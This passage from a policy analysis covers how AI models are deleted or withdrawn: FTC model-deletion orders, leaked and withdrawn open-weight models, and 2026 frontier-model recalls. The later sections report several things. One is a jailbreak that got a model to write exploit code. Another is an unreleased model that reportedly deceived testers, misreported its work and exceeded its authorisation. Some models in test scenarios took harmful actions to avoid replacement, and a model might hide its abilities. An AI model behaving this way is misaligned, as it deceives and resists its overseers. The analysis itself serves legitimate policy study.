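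| Order | Models covered | Deadline | Copies held by others | Proof required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | "algorithms or equations" that came wholly or partly from the Facebook data | 10 days after the order took effect | A sworn list of everyone who had received the data | Sworn statement within 30 days; FTC access to computers and passwords |
| Everalbum, 2021 | "models or algorithms" developed wholly or partly with users' biometric data, including photos | 90 days | Not mentioned in the deletion clause | Sworn statement; further sworn reports if the FTC asks |
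| WW/Kurbo, 2022 | "models or algorithms" developed wholly or partly with children's data | 90 days | Not mentioned in the deletion clause | Sworn statement |
| Rite Aid, agreed 2023, entered 2024 | "data, models, or algorithms" derived wholly or partly from shoppers' photos and videos | 45 days | 60 days to tell recipients, except government bodies, to delete | Sworn statement; copies of the instructions and of any replies |

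The terms for Cambridge Analytica look the toughest, but they may have had the least effect. This was the only one of the four orders made without the company's agreement. According to National Law Review's *FTC Opinion Holds False Express Privacy Claims are Material*, Cambridge Analytica never appeared or answered the complaint, so the Commission could treat the allegations as fact. The FTC's *Final Order* went to an insolvent company that probably had no one left to swear the statement. Britain's ICO had seized its computers, and for any data that a regulator still held, the ten days would begin only when the regulator returned it.

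The FTC reached consent settlements with Aleksandr Kogan, who had collected the data, and Alexander Nix, who had signed the false certificate. Both had to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it, as the FTC noted in its opinion on the case.

Everalbum attracted more attention from lawyers. The Kogan and Nix settlements had already covered algorithms in 2019, but Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021), two business lawyers, wrote that Everalbum appeared to be the first FTC settlement to require the deletion of intellectual property built with improperly obtained data. Everalbum may well have been the first company still in business to have to delete its models under an FTC settlement, and the FTC had let other earlier offenders keep theirs. According to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*, Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, called the change a "course correction"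 and said companies should not keep the "fruits" of deception.

FTC Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter compared deleting models to disgorgement, in which a court makes a wrongdoer hand back illegal profits. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) quotes her as saying that the Everalbum case showed how to apply the principle to privacy. Lawyers now call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement, although the company does not hand anything over.

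The WW/Kurbo terms closely resemble Everalbum's but add a $1.5 million penalty. The law firm Wiley reproduces them in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children’s Personal Information* (2022). The companies may not have deleted much, since a law firm's note on JD Supra found no indication of which algorithms were affected, if any. If they had trained nothing on the children's data, they could have sworn truthfully that nothing remained. The deletion clause has become fairly standard, and the FTC's order against Edmodo, an education platform, repeats it almost word for word in *United States v. Edmodo, LLC*.

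### Copies in other hands

Everalbum had marketed its facial recognition to other organisations, but the deletion clause did not require it to retrieve any copies they might have installed on their own servers. The order does bind people who act with the company and know about the order, but probably not a customer who had only bought a product.

The FTC's order against Rite Aid partly addressed copies held by third parties. The company had to identify everyone outside government who had received the photos or anything derived from them, including models. It had to send each of them the complaint and the order, tell them to delete what they had, and demand written confirmation that they had done so. It then had to forward any replies to the FTC within ten days.

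A recipient could still ignore the letter, because it had not signed the order. Government bodies were also exempt, so Rite Aid did not have to ask the police to delete any images it had given them. Even so, the FTC would receive the instructions sent to each recipient and could investigate any that failed to reply. A frontier model developer should be able to list most recipients from its contracts and access records, but not anyone who had taken a copy without permission.

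### What an oath adds

A fair objection to these orders is that nobody has to check the sworn statement. The Everalbum order does not require the company to hire an examiner or the FTC to search the company's servers. The agency can demand further reports and records within ten days, interview people who agree to talk, use its ordinary powers to compel evidence, and send staff posing as customers. Those staff might discover that a company was still selling a banned product, but they would not learn whether it had kept a copy it wasn't using.

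Perjury is a crime, so the person who certifies deletion under oath has something to lose even if the company is bankrupt. That should deter an executive who knows about a hidden copy. It does little when the executive doesn't know, because a false statement is perjury only if the person making it does not believe it. Nix, for example, might have sworn to his certificate in good faith.

For ten years, Everalbum had to give a copy of the order to its directors and to every manager whose work it affected, and get a signed acknowledgment from each. This may do more to expose cheating than more obvious safeguards, because more people would recognise a forbidden model if they later came across one, and any of them might report it. The order also required the company to keep records showing that it had complied.

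Another objection is that a company can delete a model but keep something made from it. Suppose Everalbum had used its facial-recognition model to label a million photos from another source, and then trained a second model on those labels. Much of the second model's ability would have come from customers' photos, even though it had never processed one. A court might well read the order's phrase "in whole or in part" as covering the second model. Rite Aid's order covers anything "derived" from the photos, so it would be even easier to apply to such a model.

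Broad wording does not help anyone find the second model, though. It would have a different name and different weights, and only the training records or the people who built it could link it to the first. An agreement to give up a frontier model would face the same difficulty with distilled models, so it would have to require the developer to preserve its training records.

The same phrase could also cover too much. If a company trained a large language model on thousands of sources and had no right to use one of them, an order with this wording, read literally, would require it to delete the whole model. A regulator might hesitate to ask for that, and a judge might refuse.

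### Clarifai's models

The AI company Clarifai said in 2026 that it had deleted models, although it had not signed an order itself. The dating site OkCupid had given Clarifai photos and demographic data in 2014, and some OkCupid executives had invested in the company. The FTC settled with OkCupid in late March 2026. *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*, a Reuters story published by CNA, reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data, including 3 million photos. On 16 April, Clarifai told the office of Lori Trahan, the Democratic congresswoman who later co-sponsored the Frontier Act, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and had not shared the data with anyone else.

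Reuters saw the certificate for the data. The evidence that the models were deleted is weaker because it is a company statement passed on by Trahan's office. Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. Trahan welcomed the deletion but said the FTC should never have settled for less. An FTC spokesman dismissed the issue as invented by Democrats.

Clarifai had little reason to refuse. The FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing, but it has worked for the US military and probably did not want to stay in the news over dating photos. Facial-recognition models built on data from 2014 were also unlikely to be worth much by 2026. It is unclear from the public statements whether Clarifai had used the data to train early models and then built later ones on top of them. If it had, deletion would have been a much greater loss.

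### Searching the devices

A court hearing a trade-secret case can order a much stronger check than a sworn statement. A company that accuses a former employee of taking confidential files can ask the judge to order the person to return or destroy them, and to have a forensic examiner inspect the person's devices and online accounts. In extraordinary circumstances, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows a federal judge to order a seizure without warning the other side, and to appoint a special master to find and isolate the stolen material.

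The examiner usually begins by making an exact copy of each drive, so that nobody can alter the evidence. A search of that copy may turn up the files or traces of what happened to them, such as a record that someone connected a USB drive, uploaded a folder or ran a program to wipe the disk. These traces can survive after the files are gone. If they show a USB drive that the defendant has not handed over, the examiner knows to ask for it.

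Such a search works best when the examiner knows what to look for. The company that lost the files still has the originals and can supply their hashes, and it has a strong commercial reason to pay for a thorough search. The FTC starts with less information and has many other cases to pursue, but it can obtain similar access. Its order against Cambridge Analytica required the company to let the FTC copy its computers and stored files, provide the passwords and tell the FTC before abandoning any records. The FTC would pay the cost and return each item within ten business days.

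An agreement to delete a model could include the same right of access. Copying every drive at a large developer would be impractical, so the examiner would probably focus on access logs, backup systems and the devices of staff who had been able to download the weights.

Forensic copying of a drive that holds the weights also creates another copy of the model, a problem the Swiss would have recognised. The examiner would need to guard that copy and destroy it afterwards, and the holder might reasonably ask who would check the examiner. Searching only after the holder has deleted the model would reduce the risk, although deleted files can sometimes be recovered from a drive.

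### Free to build another

None of the four orders prevented a company from training a replacement. Everalbum could develop a new facial-recognition model using its customers' photos if it clearly told them what it was doing and got their consent. Products offered only outside the United States were exempt from this requirement. Rite Aid's order went further by banning the chain from using facial recognition in its shops for five years, but it did not ban training a new model.

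Defining the models to be deleted by their training data makes sense when the wrong lies in how a company obtained that data. It would do little about a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because an equally capable model trained on lawful data would be just as dangerous. An agreement on dangerous models would have to define them by what they can do, which is harder to write down and test than where a set of photos came from.

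The freedom to rebuild also favours large companies. A post on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, argued after the Everalbum settlement that a large company could probably cope with losing a model or two, collect new data and train replacements within days or weeks. A small company might have only one model, and losing it could end the business. The post also noted that Everalbum paid no fine, though a company in its position might have survived a fine more easily.

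Slaughter's comparison with illegal profits provides a partial answer. Disgorgement is meant to remove what a company gained by breaking the rules, and what remains afterwards will always differ between companies. If a company would barely notice the deletion, a regulator can add a fine where the law allows it, as in the WW/Kurbo settlement. According to Reuters, the law did not allow a fine in the OkCupid case.

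The estimate of days or weeks also fits the small models of 2021 better than frontier models, which can take months to train. Losing its best model would set back a large developer today, but the developer would still have the staff and chips to train another. A start-up might not, so the objection that deletion burdens companies unequally remains fair.

### How long an order lasts

Everalbum's order was due to run for at least 20 years, but an order can end much sooner, as Rytr's did. The FTC had accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, of letting subscribers generate fake customer reviews. In December 2024 it approved a consent order that banned the company from offering any service for writing reviews. The order did not require Rytr to delete a model.

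In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The agency cancelled Rytr's order on 22 December 2025, about a year after approving it. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, this was the first time the FTC had acted on that instruction.

The law allows the Commission to set an order aside if the facts or the law have changed, or if the public interest requires it. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* relied on the public interest. It argued that the original complaint had not described a violation, because it did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr, or that Rytr knew of any unlawful use. The Commission normally has to explain a proposed change to the company and give it 30 days to respond.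 Rytr waived that step, and both remaining commissioners voted to set the order aside.

Rytr's order was unusually vulnerable because two commissioners had voted against it in 2024, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, was chairman by the time the FTC cancelled it. By contrast, the vote to accept the Everalbum settlement was unanimous, and a federal court approved the WW/Kurbo order, so the FTC could not cancel it alone. Still, *No More Rytr's Block*, a commentary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, counted more reopened FTC orders in 2025 than in any earlier year and concluded that little should be considered safe.

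The Rytr case matters for model deletion because only the company and the agency had to agree to end the order. An order usually exists to protect other people, such as customers whose photos were used to train a model, but they can't stop the two parties from ending it. An agreement to give up a dangerous model would have the same weakness if the developer handed the model to a single government. A new administration might want the developer to have the model back, and the developer would be unlikely to object.

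A developer that expected a later government to cancel the order would have more reason to keep a hidden copy. It would need to avoid discovery only until around the next election, and could then hope to use the model openly. Cancelling the order might not excuse an earlier false statement that the model had been deleted, but a government that no longer wanted it deleted would have little reason to investigate.

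A completed deletion is harder to reverse than a continuing ban. Rytr could offer its review service again once its order was lifted, whereas a company that had actually destroyed its model would have to train another. This is a good reason to set short deadlines, such as the 45 days Rite Aid had to delete its models. An order that allowed several years would give the developer time to wait for a friendlier government.

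## Published models that their makers tried to withdraw

A company that deletes a model under an FTC order can find most of the copies, because they are on its own servers or its partners'. Once the weights are public, strangers also have copies, and they haven't agreed to delete them. Since 2023, several developers have tried to withdraw models that were already in circulation, one after a leak and the others after releasing the files themselves.

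### LLaMA, leaked within about a week

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, somebody posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan.

The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server. BitTorrent divides a file into pieces, and everyone who downloads it also sends pieces to others, so the file stays available as long as the people connected hold a full set between them. Meta therefore had no host it could ask to delete the torrent. But users had also uploaded the model to Hugging Face and to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the companies that own those sites respond to legal letters.

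On 20 March 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice through a contractor (Meta, 2023). Meta named one repository, llama-dl, and alleged that most or all of the copies other users had made of it infringed its rights equally. GitHub therefore applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories. But llama-dl was mainly a script for downloading the weights from somewhere else. Meta had earlier shut off the link that the script relied on, and the repository's owner had moved the files to another storage service and changed the address.

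Copies of the leaked weights almost certainly survive. Few people have much reason to look for them, since Meta later published newer Llama models for anyone to download.

### WizardLM-2, online for a few hours

A team at Microsoft's research lab in Asia released WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024. The largest published version has 141 billion parameters and was fine-tuned from a model by the French developer Mistral AI. Microsoft took WizardLM-2 down within hours. The team apologized the next day and said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces abusive or offensive text. Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) reproduces the apology. Microsoft's rules required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024).

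No court or government appears to have asked for this withdrawal, so it was about as voluntary as a withdrawal can be. The developer acted through its own account, so the host did not have to make a decision. Hugging Face told users that the author had made all the WizardLM models and datasets private, including older ones, which together had more than 100,000 downloads a month. It apologised to people whose demos would stop working and said it was trying to reach the author and Microsoft to find a solution.

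Several people had already downloaded WizardLM-2 and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The withdrawal also drew attention to the model. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, described a surge of interest from people who assumed that the model must be toxic. OctoAI kept offering it under a different name and had a testing firm, Vijil, run the kind of test that Microsoft's team had missed. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, against 89.46 for the Mistral model it was built on. Both firms had services to sell, but the result suggests that the model was fairly harmless. A toxicity score would not, however, show whether a model could help somebody make a weapon.

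The WizardLM team promised to release the model again as soon as it had finished the test, but in June 2026 its Hugging Face account still listed no public models. The copy posted by alpindale, in *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, was still on the site in late July 2026, with 9,808 downloads in the previous month, though some of those probably came from servers automatically fetching the files again. Featherless was still offering commercial access to the model in May 2026 (*WizardLM-2-8x22B*, 2024).

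Microsoft had published the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone redistribute it, so it could hardly have sent the kind of copyright notice that Meta used. There is no public sign that it tried. The withdrawal does seem to have worked for a third version, a 70-billion-parameter model that the team had announced but not yet uploaded.

Microsoft released Mage-Flow, a small image generator, under the permissive MIT licence in July 2026, as ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026) reported. Microsoft later removed it from Hugging Face, but a user had saved the files around the end of July. In *Mage-Flow*, M-vdBerg offers an identical copy and promises to delete it if a rights holder asks. Microsoft can therefore easily have this copy removed, but the promise doesn't bind anyone who has downloaded the files from M-vdBerg.

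### Stable Diffusion 1.5, online for almost two years

Runway, a New York company, published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the collection of images and captions from which the model's training data came, included child abuse images. David Thiel, who wrote the report, told Fortune (2023) that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download". He addressed this request to hosts as well as developers. Fortune described the aim as making the old model disappear from all but the darkest corners of the internet.

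The model stayed on Runway's Hugging Face page for another eight months. Runway removed it on 29 August 2024, according to The Star's *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (2024). Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining, and did not mention Stanford's request. That may have been the real reason, or Runway may have preferred not to connect its model with child abuse in public.

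Stable Diffusion v1.5 had been available for almost two years when its original Hugging Face page was taken down, and people had built extensively on it. In the Hugging Face discussion *"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*, muhammad-mujtaba-ai told users to switch to another copy. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that modified versions of open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse imagery. Deleting a model's original page does not remove those modified versions.

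### What a host can remove

Hugging Face can delete a repository if its owner asks, a rights holder complains or the content breaks the site's rules. It does not always apply those rules evenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the company had removed models that imitated the Chinese president singing, partly because they impersonated him without consent, but had left up similar models of Joe Biden.

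A host can also search its own storage for files with the same hash as a deleted file, and block new uploads that match. This would catch M-vdBerg's copy of Mage-Flow, which comes with a list of its hashes. It would miss compressed versions, such as Canuma's copy of WizardLM-2, *WizardLM-2-8x22B-4bit*.

A more ambitious search would compare the numbers that make up each model, since a lightly fine-tuned model usually stays close to the original. Someone could defeat a simple comparison by reordering the units within each layer, which moves the numbers around without changing the model's answers. Casper and colleagues list tracing where models came from as an open problem. Even a perfect method would cover only files uploaded to hosts that were willing to search for copies.

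When one host removes models, users may move them to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models designed to recreate real people, after pressure from payment processors. It gave the original uploaders a short period before removal. Such notice is fair to uploaders, but it also gives other people time to make copies. 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, where Civitai users had moved them in an organised effort.

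A host has no power over files that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues contrast two of OpenAI's releases. When outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI was able to restore the previous version because the model ran on its own servers. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

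### Asking every holder

Suppose that a developer could somehow contact everyone who had a copy, and that each of them had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing to delete it and doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that no copy remains among *n* holders is

0.99ⁿ

If each holder independently has a 99 per cent chance of agreeing to delete the file, the chance that all of them agree is about 90 per cent with 10 holders, 37 per cent with 100 and roughly 0.004 per cent with 1,000. The assumption is generous, because the holders with the worst intentions are the least likely to agree. Persuading 99 per cent of holders also does little for the developer, since a single remaining holder can post the file again.

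WizardLM-2 was online for a few hours and Stable Diffusion 1.5 for almost two years, but the difference mattered little because in both cases enough people had copies to keep the model available after its maker withdrew it.

Withdrawal still has some effect. Many people download whatever the official page offers and will choose something else if the link is broken. Companies tend to avoid software of doubtful legal status. Casper and colleagues accept that ending service can make a model much less accessible. That may be worthwhile if the model's main danger is careless or casual misuse. But a model that could help a small group cause a great many deaths would remain almost as dangerous, because such a group would make the effort to find a copy.

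### Washington's argument over open weights

The performance of open models has made the question more urgent. Casper and colleagues, citing estimates from 2024 and 2025, put them 6 to 12 months behind the best closed models. In June 2026, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper wrote in The Wire China that open models had consistently lagged by a few months. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the following month, and American officials began to talk openly about restrictions.

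Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could sanction Chinese developers of open-weight models. Much of the industry objected to going any further. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for any sufficiently powerful model, whether open or closed. Both companies have a stake in the outcome, because open models compete with Anthropic's products and Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

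On 4 August the White House told leading American developers that its new voluntary testing programme would exclude their Chinese rivals' open-weight models. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, relies on unnamed people familiar with the meeting. The programme's framework may stay private. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation.

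The exemption seems to cover the wrong models. If testers find a serious problem in a closed model after its release, the company can switch it off, whereas an open model's developer can act only before publication. One defence is that the programme is voluntary and a Chinese developer might have ignored it anyway. Another is that anyone can inspect an open model after release, which Loke and Casper consider a real advantage for cooperation between countries that don't trust each other. But by then inspectors can only warn people about the model.

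MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, opposes a general ban on open models but argues that the government should test them and ban any that fail. He quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who makes the usual objection that weights spread around the world in minutes and a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that users would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. He adds that governments ban guns and pirated films without expecting to eliminate them, and that a ban would at least drive dangerous models underground.

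His reply is stronger for some models than for others. Kimi K3 needs so many chips that most people who wanted to run it would have to use a data centre, whose owner could refuse. WizardLM-2 takes up only about 70 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and can run on an expensive desktop computer. Mage-Flow needs 18 to 20 gigabytes of memory, which a single high-end graphics card can supply. People can also get weights without any platform, as they did when LLaMA spread by torrent. Control over cloud companies would therefore work best against the largest models, and would weaken as people found ways to compress them.

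MacCarthy concedes that facilities and customers abroad are the main gap, and proposes cooperating with China to close it. That would be slow, whereas a developer can decide in an afternoon not to publish a model.

### Consent before publication

Before a model is published, its developer may be the only party that has to agree to give it up. The Centre for Future Generations argues that how openly a model is released should depend on tests done beforehand. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages. The developer first offers limited access and watches for unexpected uses, then publishes the weights only if nothing alarming turns up, so it can still decide against publishing them until the last stage.

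To limit access to a model, its maker has to let people use it without giving them the files. Hugging Face lets owners "gate" a model so that only approved users can download it. *Unlocking Hugging Face Gated Models in Microsoft Foundry* (vaidyas, 2026) presents this feature as a route to responsible adoption. Gating gives the owner a list of recipients, which would help if the owner later wanted to ask for the files back. But Meta also approved LLaMA's recipients individually, and the weights were on 4chan within about a week.

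A developer that holds back a model also depends on its competitors to do the same. If open models trail the frontier by less than a year, another company may soon publish one with the same dangerous ability unless it is separately persuaded not to.

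## Frontier models withdrawn in 2026 while their weights were kept

A developer that has never published a model's weights can withdraw that model from every user at once. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to do this with its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company restored both within three weeks. In September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. There is no public sign that either company deleted any weights.

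### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners for defensive computer security work.

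Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way around the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department, signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such a letter privately tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports, and it takes effect immediately. The department had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. This one covered access to the two models by any foreign national anywhere, including those living in the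 United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic obeyed but objected publicly. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It called the jailbreak narrow and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without being jailbroken. Anthropic argued that if such a jailbreak justified a recall, hardly any company could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only under a law with a fair and transparent procedure.

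The administration gave a very different account. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the model down, and the company had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic later tested eight other models on the tasks from Amazon's report and found that all of them, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if it is correct, switching off Fable 5 did little to keep this particular ability from attackers, since Moonshot usually publishes its models' weights.

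### How access came back

On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026) to ask for the evidence behind the order. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and what would persuade the department to lift the restriction. Five days later Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

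Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign employees use the model again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained restricted, so the model with weaker safeguards came back first, presumably because the government could name everyone who would receive it.

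On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. According to Mint's *We'll begin restoring access tomorrow*, which cites Reuters, he wrote in his letter that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops harmless programming requests more often. For future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised government testers early access to both the model and its safeguards. It also offered staff and computing time for joint research.

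This outcome fits Anthropic's description of the jailbreak somewhat better than Sacks's. A government that believed it had found a working cyber weapon would probably have wanted more than a better filter and promises of cooperation. But both sides had reasons to finish quickly. Rozenshtein pointed out in the first days of the dispute that a long ban could weaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, so the government may have settled for less than it wanted.

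The order gave Anthropic no real choice. The terms on which Lutnick lifted it were closer to an agreement, although Anthropic negotiated them while its best models were switched off.

### Access without possession

Anthropic gave up its customers' access to Fable 5, and the income from it, for 19 days, but it kept the weights. Neither of its statements mentions deleting the weights or handing them to the government. Nor do Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) or Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a lawyer's account of the two letters. The speed of the models' return is stronger evidence that the weights were kept. A company that had destroyed a frontier model might need months to train it again, but Anthropic restored access the day after the controls ended.

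Anthropic almost certainly kept running Fable 5 during the suspension. It examined Amazon's findings and built a classifier to address them, and researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards. They would have needed a working model for this. The order did not prevent it, because Anthropic's American staff could still use both models.

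The order restricted who could handle the weights. Rozenshtein notes that people who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, so a control on the weights alone would affect only employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. He warns that such a control could shut out some researchers needed to fix the problem. The June order barred all of Anthropic's foreign staff from the two models for two weeks.

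He also writes that the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. This slightly oversimplifies the situation, because Anthropic sells access to Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres presumably hold copies. Anthropic's account of the suspension does not mention what happened to those copies.

Any customer could confirm that Anthropic had closed the service by trying to use it, whereas no customer could have confirmed a deletion.

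### A release that OpenAI called off

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to users.

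No government is reported to have ordered OpenAI to cancel the release, so the company acted more freely than Anthropic had in June. It also gave up less, because no customers depended on the model yet. Rai describes the release as shelved, while Moon (2026), citing the New York Times in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, describes it as scrapped. Both words refer to the release, and neither implies that OpenAI deleted the weights.

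OpenAI has probably kept the weights. Developers usually train a base model on text in a long first stage, then train it further to follow instructions and respect limits. The faults that OpenAI found are in the model's behavior, so the company could try to correct them by repeating the later stage from the same base model. If it deleted the base model, it would lose most of what it needs to make a corrected version.

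Keeping a model from the public also leaves some of the danger in place, because an unreleased model with internet access can evidently still cause trouble. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases, which suggests that it may accept more risk in models only its own staff use. Rai mentions that an experimental OpenAI model had accessed an Australian health system's database, but does not identify the model.

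### Why developers keep old weights

Storing a model's weights costs very little compared with training it. Keeping a model ready to answer users is expensive, because each additional model needs its own share of the chips.

An old model can unexpectedly become valuable again. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company quickly brought GPT-4o back. Researchers also need old models to measure how quickly AI is improving, or to check whether an old model had the same fault as a new one.

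The weights may also be needed as evidence after an accident. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill which the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu introduced in the House in July, would make preserving them a legal duty. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing. If such a model caused ten deaths by acting in a way its developer had not intended, or gained access to its own weights without permission, the secretary of homeland security could order the company to shut it down. The company would have to preserve the weights and the records of the model's operation, and the government would have to verify the shutdown, for instance by inspecting the site. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day.

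The company would therefore have to keep the model even after a disaster. This is sensible while investigators try to reproduce the failure, and would stop a company from destroying embarrassing evidence. But the bill sets no standard for guarding the preserved weights and no date after which the company may or must delete them. The IAEA's advice to Switzerland about its bomb designs covered both points.

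### Anthropic's promise to preserve

Anthropic had already promised, in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. That is much longer than any investigation would take. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised this as more than he had seen from any other AI company, but said much remained to be done to preserve access to older models.

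Two of Anthropic's four reasons are familiar ones, that some users are attached to particular models and that researchers can still learn from old ones.

Anthropic's third reason for keeping the weights is safety. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to prevent it. Anthropic is trying to train this behaviour away, and also hopes that models will be less likely to resist retirement if it does not mean deletion.

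The fourth reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement could affect. The company therefore interviews models about their development and use when it retires them, and records any preferences they express, without promising to act on them. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full case, that of Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying subscribers. The company admits that the interviews are an imperfect method because the answers can depend on how and where someone asks the questions.

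If models have interests, deleting one might be a more serious wrong than switching it off, because deletion is irreversible. A developer that believed this would have a moral reason, as well as commercial ones, to refuse a request for deletion. People outside the company would find it hard to tell which reason led it to refuse.

### A model too dangerous to store

In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström agrees that researchers need old models and thinks the possible welfare of AI systems deserves some precaution, but he rejects the argument from safety. He argues that if people have to adopt a policy because the alternative might provoke an AI into dangerous behaviour, they should not have built that AI.

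Häggström's main objection is that a developer may one day need to delete a model. He asks readers to imagine that Anthropic discovers, some time after releasing a model, that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons, attacking computers or improving itself. He thinks this quite plausible, because tests before release can miss abilities, and a sufficiently capable model might hide them. He argues that keeping the weights would then be reckless, since an outsider could steal them or an AI system could copy them outside the company, and that Anthropic ought to break its promise to keep them. He concludes that if this situation is plausible enough, the company should not have made the promise at all.

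One reply is that the events of June went well partly because Anthropic still had the weights and could examine the fault and build a defence against it. But that fault was in the safeguards, and Häggström is worried about the abilities underneath them. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's classifiers would not protect a stolen copy, so a thief would find little difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

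A commenter on Häggström's essay proposed a compromise in which the developer would move the dangerous weights to a guarded site with no network connection, let researchers study them there, and perhaps set a date for deleting them. This would answer much of the objection, because nobody could steal the weights over the internet and no AI system elsewhere could reach them. Anthropic could also keep its promise until the deletion date. But the developer would still have to find and delete every other copy.

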